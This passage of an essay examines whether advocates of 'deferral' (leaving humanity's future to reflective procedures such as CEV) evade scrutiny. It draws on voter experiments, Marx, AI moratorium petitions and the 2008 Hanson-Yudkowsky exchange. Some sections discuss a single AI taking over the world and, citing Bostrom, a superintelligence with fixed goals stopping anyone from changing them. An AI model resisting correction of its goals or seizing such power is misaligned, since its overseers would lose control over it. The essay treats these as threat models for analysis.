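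Tiemann doesn't count the 40.2% as a penalty for vagueness, because the centre-right party got a similar share when both parties were precise and the sample leaned left. But he also writes that the precise party's side was chosen at random. The leftward lean should then have largely cancelled out, so even a party that stated a range may have lost some votes by being vague. The silent party did much worse either way.

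Voters may not have disliked the silence itself. Tiemann thinks they were mostly judging the parties' integrity and competence, but he says his design can't separate those judgments from voters' views on policy. Both unpopular parties had discreditable reasons for being unclear, since one was dodging questions and the other was quarrelling. An advocate of deferral offers a different reason, that nobody yet knows enough to say, and she can describe a procedure for finding out. Voters might accept that reason, or they might decide she is dodging questions too.

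Vagueness fares worse in studies of named politicians. Simas's *Medicare for All, Some, or None* used a survey experiment to test the effect of Kamala Harris's unclear position on health care before the 2020 presidential election. The ambiguity gave Harris little or no advantage over two leading Democratic rivals. It hurt her with some participants when they compared her with Elizabeth Warren, and it made participants like her less relative to Donald Trump. Cahill, who studied elections to the US House of Representatives, concluded that politicians should aim for clarity and consistency.

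Evidence from real elections is hard to interpret, however, because people pay more attention to candidates they already like and so know more about their positions, as Tomz and Van Houweling point out. An unpopular candidate may seem vague because voters paid them less attention. The way in which a position is unclear also seems to matter. Tiemann reports that Nasr showed 22,000 people in fourteen European countries four kinds of unclear statements about European integration, including vague ones and flip-flops. The effect on votes depended on the kind of statement and the political context, and in many contexts being unclear could win votes.

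### Marx and the recipes

An experiment that lasts ten minutes can't show whether people will work for an undescribed future for decades. Socialism is the best-known historical case. In 1873, in an afterword to *Capital*, Karl Marx mocked a French reviewer who had complained that he only analysed existing facts and didn't write recipes for "the cook-shops of the future". Marx did sketch a first stage of communism in which people would draw goods in proportion to their work, and a later one in which they would receive what they needed. But he gave almost no account of how anyone would run a factory or decide how much bread to bake.

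The movement grew enormously anyway. In 1912 the German Social Democrats, whose official doctrine was Marxist, won more than a third of the national vote. So the simplest form of the motivation charge, that nobody will work for a future without a blueprint, can't be true.

But the Social Democrats' supporters had plenty of other things to picture. The party's Erfurt programme of 1891 demanded an eight-hour working day, votes for women and free medical care. August Bebel, one of the party's leaders, described life under socialism at some length in *Woman and Socialism*, which became one of the movement's most widely read books. Marxists also told workers that history was on their side, and workers who expected to win had a reason to make an effort. An advocate of deferral can't offer that reason, because she can't promise that humanity will reflect well.

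Two later philosophers who knew Marx's work well thought his refusal was a mistake. G. A. Cohen, in *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000), traced it to the idea that socialism develops inside capitalism and that politics, like a midwife, only has to deliver it, not design it. Cohen thought this was plainly false. He argued that a social problem doesn't always produce its own solution, and that people who won't describe the society they want in detail have no reason to expect one they will like.

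David Leopold, in *On Marxian Utopophobia* (2016), distinguished three reasons Marx and Engels had for avoiding blueprints and found none of them convincing. The first is that blueprints are undemocratic because they take decisions away from the people who will live under them. But those people can be allowed to vote on a plan, change it or reject it. The second is that a useful blueprint would need impossibly accurate knowledge of the future. That depends on how accurate it has to be, since architects draw useful plans without knowing who will live in the house. The third, which Cohen also criticized, is that blueprints are unnecessary because history will supply the solutions.

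Advocates of deferral rely on reasons similar to the first two, but not on the last, because they generally think that the future could go very badly. That makes the lack of a design more worrying for them than it was for Marx. Cohen's complaint is also mainly about what happens after a movement succeeds. People were willing to fight for a socialist economy that hadn't been described, but when the Bolsheviks took power in 1917, they had little idea how to run one. They tried requisitioning grain and suppressing private trade, and by 1921 they were bringing markets back.

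We can't tell from one case how much the lack of a blueprint helped or hurt German socialism, because we can't observe how the movement would have fared if Marx had written one. Low wages, long hours, growing cities and strong trade unions contributed to its support, and twelve years of government persecution may have made it more united. Many supporters had probably never read Marx and didn't know what he had declined to describe.

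Choosing the case because it is famous also biases the answer, because movements with vague aims that attracted nobody don't get into the history books. Another case would suggest a different lesson. In 1840 Étienne Cabet published a novel describing an ideal country called Icaria in great detail, and it won him a large following among French workers. Some emigrated to America to build it, but their colonies stayed small. A blueprint therefore attracted support in Cabet's case, though Marx's refusal to provide one didn't prevent his movement from gaining support. To learn more, a historian would have to compare many movements, including forgotten ones, and allow for the conditions in which each grew.

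### Campaigns for a limit

Recent campaigns about AI have tried a third way, asking people to support a limit without specifying what future they want. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that this could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice also signed, though they would probably not endorse the same description of a good society.

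In July 2026 another letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, launched with signatures from more than 1,100 AI company employees. It too was about limiting the development of advanced AI, not what society should look like afterwards.

Both appeals are vague in a different way from the candidates in the experiments. Tomz and Van Houweling's vague candidate wouldn't say how much he would spend. A person who signs a call for a ban says fairly exactly what she wants governments to do and leaves open only the ban's ultimate purpose. Voters who dislike evasive politicians may not object to that.

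Fear of a bad future may also supply some of the motivation that a picture of a good one would otherwise have to. *Utopia and Ideology in Cultural Dynamics* suggests that an image of the worst possible society can guide people's efforts much as an ideal one can, because they try to avoid it. If that is why people sign, the campaigns are evidence that a future people can picture and dread will motivate them. The critic never denied this, and it doesn't show that anyone is excited about leaving the good future open.

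A signature shows that someone was willing to be counted in favour of a text, but not why. One person may have signed the 2025 statement because she expects superintelligence to kill everyone, another because he expects it to take his job, and a third because a friend asked. Organisers also don't count the people who read the text and decline to sign. The 1,100 employees' signatures are more informative than most, because these employees know the technology well and may have risked annoying their employers. But they chose to sign, so their signatures don't show what their colleagues think, and 1,100 people would be 22% of a workforce of 5,000 but only about 2% of one of 50,000.

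Signing also doesn't show how much someone would give up. Adding a name to a web page takes about a minute, while the long moratorium would require people to go without medicines for the sake of a decision that their descendants might make. An experiment could come closer to measuring this by offering everyone the same moratorium and randomly varying only the reason for it. One group would read about a particular good future, another would read that humanity will choose its future after long reflection, and a third would read only about the danger. The researchers could then ask participants for money, and ask for more a year later.

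## Whether deferral conceals what its advocates want

Someone asked to go without a new medicine because of a moratorium may want to know what its supporters hope will follow. According to the scrutiny charge, deferral lets supporters avoid the question by answering that humanity will decide, so nobody gets to examine what the supporters themselves hope for. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in public in December 2008, and both had trouble saying what they wanted.

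### The exchange of December 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky spent about a month debating, on a blog they shared, whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it would take over the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) later collected their posts and comments. During the debate, on 9 December, Hanson described the future he thought Yudkowsky had in mind. A small team of geniuses would build an AI that "forever loves what that genius team wants it to love", and it would become "a God to rule us all". Hanson guessed that the creators would tell it to love themselves, their descendants, their associates and their values.

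Yudkowsky replied that this didn't represent his views "even poorly", and asked what was good about the future Hanson expected, in which competition would keep changing people's values. Hanson answered that he was describing the universe as it is, not as he wanted it to be. He didn't say what he hoped for, but readers could learn something about his tastes from one example he gave of a change he could accept. Ems, the software copies of human brains that he expected to exist, might be only mildly upset at dying if recent copies of them lived on.

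In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky then insisted that responsible programmers have an AI extrapolate everyone's values rather than give it their own. A commenter, whom Yudkowsky answered as Hanson, objected that if a man loves whichever woman a panel of judges selects, the love is still his, just as it would be if he loved Suzy. The commenter said Yudkowsky's plan might give the AI a superior love, but it would still be Yudkowsky's, and many people would see the attempt as an act of war against them.

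Yudkowsky replied that someone who volunteers to cut a pie into three shares shows that he values fairness, but is not morally equivalent to someone who seizes the whole pie. He added that carrying out everyone's considered wishes was his attempt to be fair, not something he enjoyed the way he enjoyed cookies. This is a good answer to an accusation of greed, but it also shows that he had wishes of his own, which he had to leave out of the machine to be fair.

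On 15 December, Yudkowsky complained that Hanson was accusing him of trying to take over the world, and asked what Hanson would do with unlimited power. He stipulated that the power would work exactly as its owner intended, so the owner couldn't claim that he had to crush his enemies, or that he wanted to help but couldn't. Doing nothing would leave the sick and the poor as they were. Yudkowsky wrote that an owner who left the decision to others, saying it wasn't his place to decide, would be "responsible for the consequences of that decision as well", and should at least explain how this differed from doing nothing. He made an exception for somebody who does nothing because he doesn't trust himself not to destroy the world.

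Hanson imagined a dozen people standing around a magic ring. If he thought somebody was about to grab it and would use it worse than he would, he would take it himself. Then he would think very carefully, decide whom to ask for advice, and listen to them. Yudkowsky called taking advice "still something of an evasion" and asked what advice Hanson would give himself. When that didn't work, he asked what Hanson would say if the economist Tyler Cowen had the ring and wanted his advice. Hanson said he would recommend "no sudden moves". He couldn't say what he would conclude after thinking carefully, because if he already knew, he wouldn't need to think.

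Hanson's answer is very close to CEV, which also begins by finding out what people would think if they knew more and thought longer. If his answer was an evasion, Yudkowsky's plan was open to the same complaint, as Yudkowsky admitted the next day. He wrote that he had once claimed superintelligences would inevitably do what was right, and had later proposed leaving the decision to a nice one. That was still the plan, but in proposing it, he wrote, "I, personally, was ducking the question". He had ducked it because he expected to answer badly, like an ape who imagines that human intelligence would get him a lot more bananas. He had since come to distrust designers who never attempt the question themselves, and compared them to someone who designs an arithmetic chip without ever trying a sum.

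The admission partly supports the critic, because Yudkowsky had advocated deferral for years without seriously working out what he would want. But he couldn't have been hiding wishes he hadn't worked out, at least not in any detail. The critic could instead complain that deferral had let Yudkowsky neglect the question, which is less sinister than concealment but might matter as much to people who have to live with the result.

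### Why Hanson did not want to answer

Hanson left the question alone because he thought a small group was unlikely ever to gain such power, a reason that had little to do with modesty or secrecy. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, as Hanson and Yudkowsky record, he approved of someone working on the problem but feared that people who overestimated its likelihood would neglect other issues. He asked whether the thinking could be delayed until the problem appeared, since having an answer ready for an unlikely event was "very expensive". The next day he asked why he should work hard on his three wishes if he would probably never meet a genie. In a public debate with Yudkowsky in 2011, he still said that he disputed only the probability.

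Suppose working out a careful answer would take Hanson 200 hours, and would save him the equivalent of 10,000 hours of trouble if he ever got the ring. If he puts the chance of getting it at 1%, the expected saving is 100 hours and he should do something else. At 5% it is 500 hours, and he should start thinking. One reader of the exchange suggested that the thinking could also help Hanson if he never got the ring, because he might discover a wish that was easy enough to grant without magic.

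By the same calculation, Yudkowsky has much less of an excuse. He thought an AI could gain this kind of power and was trying to make sure the first one to do so had good goals. Someone who expects to help decide what such a machine does has more reason to examine his own wishes than an economist who doubts anybody will build it, and other people have more reason to ask him what they are.

### What Yudkowsky has said he wants

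Deferral could shield an advocate from scrutiny in three ways. He could keep quiet about his own wishes, build them into the procedure while claiming to leave the outcome open, or discourage people from discussing where the procedure would lead. Yudkowsky's writings contain evidence on all three.

He had already stated some of his wishes in 2004, when he published a list of what he values in humanity. It included love, laughter, mischief, fairness, compassion, sexuality, self-reliance and moral argument. He also said that he valued the lives and liberties of the six billion people then alive, and of the far larger number who might later live among the stars. A critic can fairly object that the list isn't ranked. Almost everyone likes happiness and self-reliance, but people disagree about which should give way when they conflict.

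Yudkowsky was more revealing in his answer to a reader, Christian Rovner, who worried that CEV might let a majority coerce a minority. Yudkowsky wrote that he used to be a libertarian who ruled out even the smallest effect on another person without consent. He was no longer sure, because removing all such effects would remove much of human nature, including parts he thought worth keeping. He considered that he might later turn out to be among the 5% of humanity whose philosophies led to pure libertarianism, and would have thrown away his one chance to free everyone. Readers can disagree with this answer, which makes it more useful for scrutiny than a list of things that nearly everyone enjoys.

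Another reader asked whether Yudkowsky was proposing CEV because his moral philosophy told him to want whatever everyone else wanted. He said no, explaining that he had his own moral philosophy, which might or might not take humanity's extrapolated volition into account, and that CEV was "just my attempt not to be a jerk". He openly separated what he wanted from what he proposed to build, but he didn't fully describe his moral philosophy in his answer.

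He filled in some of the gap in 2008 with *What I Think, If Not Why*, where he called himself strongly individualistic and said his most painful memories were of people who thought they knew better than he did and acted on his behalf. He imagined a good superintelligence that would set up a world with better rules, fade into the background, and vanish when people no longer needed it. He said he was barred from programming any of this into an AI, but readers now knew enough to question this vision. Someone who wants a close religious community, or who would like a wise machine to go on giving advice, might not want to live in the world he imagined.

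Yudkowsky therefore said more about his hopes than the charge of concealment suggests, but his statements were scattered through a long technical paper and several blog posts. A legislator who read only the definition of CEV would miss most of them. Yudkowsky is also unusually talkative for an advocate, and his candour is not evidence of whether other supporters of deferral, who have never described a good future, are hiding anything.

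### Wishes built into the procedure

An advocate who says nothing about his hopes can still influence the outcome by choosing the procedure. Yudkowsky acknowledged this in 2004 when he wrote that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". He accepted that the programmers' choices might have a huge effect on humanity's destiny, though he added that a bird chirping at their window might too. Different starting procedures might all lead to much the same result, or they might settle permanently on different ones. He wasn't troubled by the second possibility as long as people ended up in "a Nice Place to Live", but somebody has to judge which places are nice.

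Yudkowsky's main safeguard was to ask what advice he would give his enemies. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were able to build a superintelligence and humble enough to fear their own mistakes. He would tell them not to trust their present selves, and to extrapolate everyone's wishes instead of imposing their own. He thought they would give him the same advice, so he should follow it. Similarly, if a man named Dennis says that fairness requires Dennis to own the world, other people would advise the programmers to ignore him. Yudkowsky said he would delete people's own names from any advice they gave before reading it.

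The test exposes a programmer who wants to rule, but a programmer with a more general preference can pass it. The al-Qaeda programmers might want the AI to extrapolate people's values a long way because they expect a wiser humanity to embrace Islam. Yudkowsky might accept the same procedure while expecting a wiser humanity to become atheist. He also said that he wouldn't want the terrorists to inspect the result before switching the machine on: "I want them to think of Islam triumphant, and not be tempted to meddle."

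The remark is half a joke, but it describes a real advantage of leaving the outcome unspecified. People who would fight over the result can agree on the procedure because each side expects to win. If one side found out who was right, the agreement might collapse. An advocate therefore has a motive to keep quiet about what he expects, even if he has been open about what he wants. Yudkowsky published his expectation along with the joke, so he wasn't concealing it, but a more discreet advocate could have left it out.

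There is good evidence that Yudkowsky tried to keep his own preferences out of the design. Rovner wanted CEV to protect inalienable rights from majority vote. Yudkowsky guessed that whatever replaced the first version of CEV would have a bill of rights, but he wouldn't write one himself. He thought that if he tried to list ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He also refused to bias the extrapolation towards kindness, though he admitted that selfish people might outvote everyone else.

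### Three attempts

The programmers could also influence the outcome if they could run the procedure, look at the result and start again. Yudkowsky forbade them to adjust a running CEV, but he let them switch it off. They could then try something else, such as extrapolating an idealised human with a push towards altruism, or an imaginary civilisation of very nice people. These substitutes reflect the programmers' tastes more than the original does, because somebody has to decide what counts as nice.

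He compared hunting for a result that suited the programmers to gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party. He would allow "at least three tries", which he described as 1.6 bits of influence over the future. Choosing between two equally likely options takes one bit, and choosing among *n* takes log₂ *n* bits, so three options come to about 1.6 bits. Sixteen options, which he thought programmers should be extremely reluctant to try, would come to 4 bits.

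How much the programmer can achieve with 1.6 bits depends on what he wants. Suppose he wants a future without private property, each procedure has a 10% chance of producing one, and the results are independent. If he switches off every run he dislikes, he has a 27% chance of success within three attempts and about 81% within sixteen. If half of all procedures would give him what he wants, three attempts raise his chance from 50% to 87.5%. So a limit of three attempts protects people well against eccentric wishes but not against common ones, such as a preference for one of two popular religions.

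The limit also doesn't count decisions made before the first attempt. If programmers settle ten independent yes-or-no questions about whose wishes to include and how to extrapolate them, they have chosen one of 1,024 procedures, which takes 10 bits. Many of these choices might not affect the outcome, but if some do, a programmer who understands the system well could get what he wants on the first run without anyone accusing him of gerrymandering.

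Outsiders would have trouble telling whether the programmers had rejected a result because the procedure was faulty or because they disliked the answer. To make this easier, Yudkowsky suggested that an automatic search should look only for a procedure on which people's wishes cohere, consider at most three alternatives, and stop at the first one that is good enough. A "Last Judge" would then check that the answer made sense and reply with a single yes or no. If the programmers published such rules in advance, outsiders could at least see when the programmers broke them. The limit of three was only advice, though, and Yudkowsky thought it might be better to exceed it than to let humanity perish.

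Even if everyone followed the rules, people might not know whom to blame for a bad outcome. Yudkowsky was willing to assign moral responsibility for CEV's fixing things in general to the Singularity Institute, where he worked, and its donors. But he conceded that responsibility for any specific choice would be hard to trace, because perhaps no human had intended it. If a CEV abolished private property, its builders could truthfully say that they had never proposed it, whereas an elected government that did the same would have ministers who had voted for it.

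### A price on speculation

Yudkowsky's rule that people must pay at least $10 to speculate about CEV on the SL4 mailing list looks more like an attempt to avoid scrutiny. The money went to the Singularity Institute, and past donations counted, so critics who had never donated had to pay when generous supporters didn't. Pointing out a problem was free, but he warned that he would bill anyone who disguised speculation by adding "which could be a problem if", which left him to judge what was a real problem.

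His reason was that the subject was too enjoyable. He said people would rather argue about morality than do difficult mathematics, and he compared them to revolutionaries who spend their days in cafés writing constitutions for a government that doesn't exist. If nobody could make an AI pursue a chosen goal, its designer's intentions would have no effect on what it did. He thought saying what the AI should do was the easy part, like explaining why one wants to fly to London, while the technical work was like explaining how a Boeing 747 works.

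This is a sensible reason for a small group of researchers to limit their conversations. The rule applied to one mailing list, and anybody could speculate elsewhere for free. It covered predictions about what CEV would do, not questions about what Yudkowsky himself wanted. He answered some of those questions in the same paper, which suggests he wasn't trying to hide his hopes. Four years later he was publishing his posts on Fun Theory, which are much closer to the kind of discussion he had charged for.

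But the reason doesn't work as well for people outside the group. An engineer can work on the 747 without caring where it goes, but a passenger wants to know before she buys a ticket. Donors, and anyone deciding whether to permit such a project, are in the passenger's position. They can't judge the mathematics, so they depend on the kind of speculation the rule discouraged. They also often have to speculate before they can find a problem. Rovner's worry about coercion began when he imagined an outcome that made him uncomfortable, and he said he couldn't explain why it did.

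Discouraging discussion can also leave aims vague for longer than anyone intended. In the comments on *What I Think, If Not Why*, a later reader complained that nobody seemed to want to clarify the goal because even talking about it was apparently so disruptive. The reader was exasperated that the main account of it was still a 2004 paper marked as already obsolete. Yudkowsky had indeed written in that paper that part of it was out of date two days after he wrote it, and that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005. Critics of a proposal that carries such warnings can never be sure its author still holds it.

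### Frankness about power

In an essay on people who want to control the future, Carlsmith quotes advocates who are open about the size of their ambitions. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote that he wants to rule the universe. He meant that human beings, or something that respects them, should be in charge, though he would accept the job himself. He thought uncontrolled competition would otherwise destroy art, love and everything else people value. His solution was a "Gardener" who would look after the whole universe on behalf of human values. Yudkowsky has said he wants to "eat the galaxies" and turn them into living beings who look about themselves with wonder.

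These two don't hide their interest in power. But Alexander's gardener would serve "human values", and he doesn't say in the passage what the gardener would do when people disagree. An advocate can be frank about how much he wants somebody to control without saying what the control is for. Hanson's remark about a God to rule everyone was about the amount of power, but most people would also want to know whether this God would let them keep their house or their religion.

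Carlsmith explains that many people are suspicious of anyone who seeks power, even with good intentions, because they have learned from history how often power-seekers rationalise and become corrupt. He mentions effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible and are puzzled when people remain suspicious after hearing this. He also thinks that accepting power that comes with no drawbacks, ethical or otherwise, is very different from trying to become a dictator. Hanson's willingness to take the ring before someone worse did is closer to acceptance. Building the machine would be harder to describe that way, even for someone who planned to hand it over to humanity at once.

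Carlsmith also describes a line of thought that makes an advocate's private values seem more important than usual. People normally prefer a wise president to a foolish one. But if technology let anyone become as intelligent and well informed as they liked, Abraham Lincoln would lose that advantage, and he would differ from other candidates mainly in what he cared about. A public that accepted this would ask what the builders cared about before asking whether they were clever. An advocate of CEV can reply that the builders' values won't matter because the machine will consult everyone's, but this is reassuring only to the extent that the procedure keeps the builders' preferences out.

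In 2004, Yudkowsky made a similar complaint about his critics. He said they kept objecting on behalf of the imaginary Dennis, and he had not yet heard any of them object on their own behalf. If they proposed a concrete alternative and said what they wanted, they would have to face objections too. Hanson's replies in 2008 partly bear this out, since he criticised what he took to be Yudkowsky's vision and then declined to offer his own. But a critic who wants nobody to have unlimited power doesn't need a plan for using it, just as a resident who opposes a new airport can reasonably ask where the runway will go without ever having designed an airport.

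## The defence that deferral is honest modesty

Advocates of deferral usually deny that they are dodging the question. They say they don't describe a good future because they would probably get it wrong, nobody gave them the right to choose for everyone else, and people would fight over a machine that served one group's wishes. These reasons are independent, so a critic has to answer all three.

### Getting it wrong for good

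The argument from error starts from how hard it is to write down a correct list of values. Yudkowsky guessed that if he listed rights, he would get three in ten wrong, which gives each a 70% chance of being correct. If the chances are independent, a list of ten has about a 3% chance (0.7¹⁰) of containing no mistake. He also worried about omissions, because he thought human psychology contains hundreds of drives. An AI that understood ten of them perfectly would trample on the rest, and might keep people safe by taking away their liberty. The philosopher William Frankena made a long list of things worth having for their own sake, beginning with life, consciousness and health, but even that list is certainly incomplete, according to Arbital.

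People can repeal a bad law, but a superintelligence with a fixed goal would have a reason to stop anyone from changing it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that if one AI became powerful enough to shape the whole future, any mistake in the values its designers gave it could last as long as the AI did. He also points out that no ethical theory has the support of most philosophers. If at most one theory is right, most philosophers must be wrong, and there is little reason to expect programmers to do better.

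History makes this more worrying. Yudkowsky was writing when many people could still remember black Americans having to ride at the back of the bus. He wondered which normal practices of his time would horrify later generations, and gave sending children to school and keeping chimpanzees in cages as possible examples. MacAskill extends his complaint about past utopias to the present, and expects any utopia designed today to look abhorrent to our "more-enlightened descendants".

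But people would probably think their ancestors were wrong whichever way opinion had moved. A participant in an online discussion of Bostrom's book imagined one society that moves from morality A to morality B and another that moves from B to A. Both would believe they had improved. The example still supports caution, because A and B can't both be right. But it gives no reason to think that later people are wiser, and anyone who wants to leave the decision to them needs such a reason.

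Arbital accepts that moral change is not always progress. If an AI waited a thousand years and asked people what they thought, it might find that they had tinkered with their brains and accidentally put themselves into permanent bliss. CEV therefore counts only certain kinds of change, such as those from learning or argument.

Here the modesty begins to look selective, because the advocate doubts everyone's present opinion of the good life, including her own, but is confident about which changes of mind count as improvements. Readers raised this objection against Nate Soares, who then ran the research institute where Yudkowsky works. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), Soares argued that a small group may have to use powerful AI to prevent a catastrophe, but should then hand the question of how to shape the universe to some healthy process that lets morality develop.

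One reader replied, "There is no neutral procedure," and compared the problem to extending a railway line past the last station on the map, where several routes are possible. The reader argued that people's preferences about how to extrapolate preferences are still preferences, so even a good procedure reflects the preferences of whoever picks it. The reader accepted this and objected only to presenting the choice as neutral.

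An advocate can answer that a mistake in a procedure is easier to repair than a mistake in a list, because CEV's initial dynamic can replace itself with one that people prefer. But this repair works only if the mistakes don't stop the dynamic from finding out what people prefer.

Arbital records a mistake in one way of combining extrapolated wishes, which treats people as delegates who bargain over what the AI should do. In a version that Bostrom had suggested for weighing rival moral theories, if the delegates can't agree, a randomly chosen one becomes dictator. Thomas Cederborg noticed that this gives enormous power to anyone who sincerely wants to hurt others. Suppose 1% of people would create a hell for everybody else, and this hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If the bargaining fails, the other 99% face a 99% chance of a heaven worth 1 and a 1% chance of a hell worth −100,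 for an expected value of −0.01. They would do better to accept a deal worth 0, in which they get nothing and the 1% get the entire future.

Yudkowsky agreed in a note he added to Arbital in 2023. He wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a flaw, potentially including himself, wasn't smart enough to implement CEV. He added that CEV probably wasn't a good thing for ordinary humans to attempt, even if they had a long time to deliberate. He was therefore as modest about the procedure as about ends, but this left him without a procedure that he would trust present-day people to build.

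### Advice for hostile programmers

The argument from fairness is that even a programmer with excellent values has no special claim to decide how other people will live. Yudkowsky called AI programmers "ordinary shmucks" who don't deserve a larger vote than anybody else. Arbital gives the example of a programmer who has the AI provide everyone with a volcano lair because he thinks volcano lairs are neat. He is ignoring everyone who doesn't want one, even though he isn't being selfish.

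Yudkowsky used his imaginary al-Qaeda programmers to work out what a fair programmer should build. These programmers would reduce the United States to ash and subordinate women to men, but they fear that their own mistakes will spoil a future in which Islam spreads across the galaxies.

One of them proposes a thought experiment in which an atheist American Jew is writing a superintelligence, and asks what advice would prevent even someone so wicked from ruining the future of Islam. A colleague suggests telling him to study the Qur'an and do what it says. The others point out that he would never take that advice and might misinterpret the Qur'an if he did. They need advice general enough to rescue a person from fundamental errors he doesn't know he is making. If they find some, they can persuade him to follow it by showing him that he would want them to follow it too.

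Yudkowsky expects them to recommend something like CEV, and he would recommend the same to them. Extrapolating him alone wouldn't satisfy them, because they would fear that his mistakes went too deep. They would ask him to include the whole world, since they couldn't get him to include only Muslims. They would also ask him to extrapolate to medium distance, which they think is far enough for everyone to see the light of Islam. Neither side knows what to say about long-distance wishes, so both would leave those to people's medium-distance wishes.

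The thought experiment works against a programmer who wants to make an exception for himself. But it produces agreement only by assuming that the terrorists are careful people who fear their own mistakes, and such people have already accepted the argument from error. A fanatic who is certain he is right would see no need for advice that also suits his enemies.

Even careful people might give one another different advice. The terrorists could propose including everyone who has ever lived, since past generations were generally more religious, and Yudkowsky could object. Neither position names a side, so the rule against naming oneself can't decide between them.

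Arbital's choices about whose values to extrapolate are sensible compromises, but they depend on who is able to object as well as on what is fair. The page describes living people as a simple group that includes everybody in the current political process, and it leaves out the dead partly because they can't complain. Animals can't withdraw their political support either, so a vegan who wants to protect them may have to spend some of her own bargaining strength on it. Yet small children and tribes that have never heard of AI do count, partly because ignoring them would be unkind and partly because the children's relatives might take offence.

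The argument from fairness is also open to the complaint that advocates call their firmly held views "modesty". Giving every living person equal weight is a strong moral position, and somebody who thinks the wise should rule, or that scripture has settled the matter, will not find it modest. Soares wrote that researchers in his field take for granted egalitarianism, opposition to nationalism, concern for future minds and the view that a mind needn't be biological to matter, along with moral humility. Most of these views are attractive, but people who took them for granted would already have firm views about what a good future contains.

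A defender of Soares was even franker in the discussion below the essay. The defender didn't expect a Catholic's extrapolated wishes to clash with those of a hedonic utilitarian, who thinks that only pleasure and suffering matter in the end, and argued that Catholicism is false and wouldn't survive reflection. The defender would also have bet against hedonic utilitarianism, but thought that question much more open. So although the procedure gives a Catholic an equal vote, at least one of its supporters expects it to count the vote of a version of her who has stopped believing in her religion. The supporter may be right, but it isn't modest to expect that Catholics would give up their religion on reflection.

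### Peace at no cost to the advocate

People who can't agree about morality may still want to avoid a war over it. Yudkowsky admitted he didn't know whether two careful AI projects would have anything to fight over. He thought they would probably agree that they didn't know, and could then agree not to care. The initial dynamic wouldn't mention Democrats and Republicans, or whether Germany or France should have Alsace-Lorraine, so a faction would find little in it to capture. He joked that he would roll dice to choose the program's random starting numbers if the outcome depended on them.

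Arbital explains how this might work among five people. Alice wants the AI to follow her extrapolated wishes and ignore Bob's. To get support from Carol, Dennis and Evelyn, she has to convince them that her wishes are more likely than Bob's to match theirs. She can't easily do that while nobody knows what anyone's extrapolated wishes are, so the obvious compromise is to include all five people.

A reader of Arbital's page pointed out that fairness and peace may require different procedures. If the aim is to prevent conflict, the natural approach is to give each person enough influence that he gains nothing by breaking the agreement. Equal votes would take away most of the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators who could wreck the project. An investor who now expects a large say in the future would get one vote among billions. An advocate might reply that superintelligence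 will create so much wealth that nobody needs to fight. The reader accepted this for people who only want happy, normal lives, but many people also care about what the rest of the world is like, and their wishes would still conflict.

A procedure that keeps the peace because each side expects to do well out of it doesn't require anyone to give up much. Soares guessed that an AI following only his own extrapolated wishes would do much the same as one following all of humanity's. He cares about fairness and about people choosing their own future, so his extrapolated self would probably hand the decision back to humanity. This is generous, but it also means he expects to give up little or nothing by deferring. Someone who secretly expected everyone to come round to his views could support the same procedure just as readily.

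Deferring is so easy that outsiders have trouble telling an honest advocate from an evasive one. Suppose a legislator thinks an advocate is equally likely to be modest or evasive. She also thinks that 95% of modest advocates would tell her that humanity should decide, and that 90% of evasive ones would too, since any other answer might alarm her. If the advocate gives that answer, the probability that he is modest rises only from 50% to about 51%.

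Soares anticipated this kind of cynicism. He wrote that, as far as he knew, all the serious researchers were trying to work out how to avoid leaving their fingerprints on the future, and that a cynic wouldn't have predicted this. Working on that problem is better evidence of modesty than claiming to be modest. If 60% of modest researchers would work on it, compared with 30% of evasive ones, learning that a researcher had done so would raise the legislator's probability that the researcher was modest from 50% to 67%. But she would first have to see the work and be able to tell that it was about giving power away.

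In his 2004 paper, Yudkowsky mocked people who hear about others' mistakes and treat them as a moral lesson in humility. They abase themselves and admit that in theory they could be wrong, then carry on without adding a single safeguard. He also wrote, "Anyone can not take over the world when it seems like a bad idea." In his view, restraint counts only when someone has the power and feels sure that using it would do good.

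### Trying the sum oneself

Yudkowsky's comparison with an arithmetic chip suggests a test of an advocate's modesty. If the chip's designer can't even try to add 17 and 25 on paper, it isn't clear how she knows that the chip is adding. He thought it equally suspicious for someone to trust a procedure to answer a difficult question with no idea how to begin answering it themselves.

He excused deferral only when a calculation included a step nobody could do by hand, such as one with a septillion operations. But he doubted that this was what stopped people from saying what they wanted from the future. He thought that somebody with a program certain to explain why anything exists at all should be able to try the same line of reasoning herself.

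An advocate of CEV could try the test on whether people should be able to live for a thousand years. She could list the facts she would like to know, read the best arguments on each side, and ask whether she has any motives she would be ashamed of. Then she could write down what she thinks she would conclude after further reflection. If she has no idea how to start, she may not understand what she means by "what we would want if we knew more".

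The test requires only an attempt, not the right answer, so even a very modest person can meet it. Yudkowsky probably had good reason to expect his answer to be bad, but a student who expects to fail an exam can still write an answer, and her teacher will learn more from it than from a blank page.

The comparison has a weakness, because a chip designer can check the chip against thousands of sums with known answers, while nobody has a similar set of moral questions for checking a CEV. In Arbital's example, the ancient Greeks build a CEV, look at its result before switching it on, and are horrified to find a future without glorious deaths in battle. They mistake a correct answer for a fault and override it. If they refuse to look, they could miss a real fault that makes the CEV turn the world into paperclips. Having their own answer ready would help them recognise the paperclips, but it would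 also make them more likely to reject a good future that didn't match.

### Publishing a guess without building it in

An advocate who tries to work out people's extrapolated values in private may satisfy herself, but nobody else can examine the result. If she publishes it, people may suspect that she means to impose it on them. However, she can publish it without imposing it, just as a doctor can tell a patient which treatment she would choose in his place and still leave the choice to him.

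Yudkowsky's Fun Theory essays, from 2008 and 2009, are the clearest case of a CEV advocate publishing a guess in this way. In them he asked how much fun the universe can hold and whether people with very long lives would run out of it. He thought a good life would include challenges that stay complex and new, vivid sensory experience, and a chance for people to live by their own strength. He also argued that nobody should lightly create a new kind of person, because that person's life has to be worth living too.

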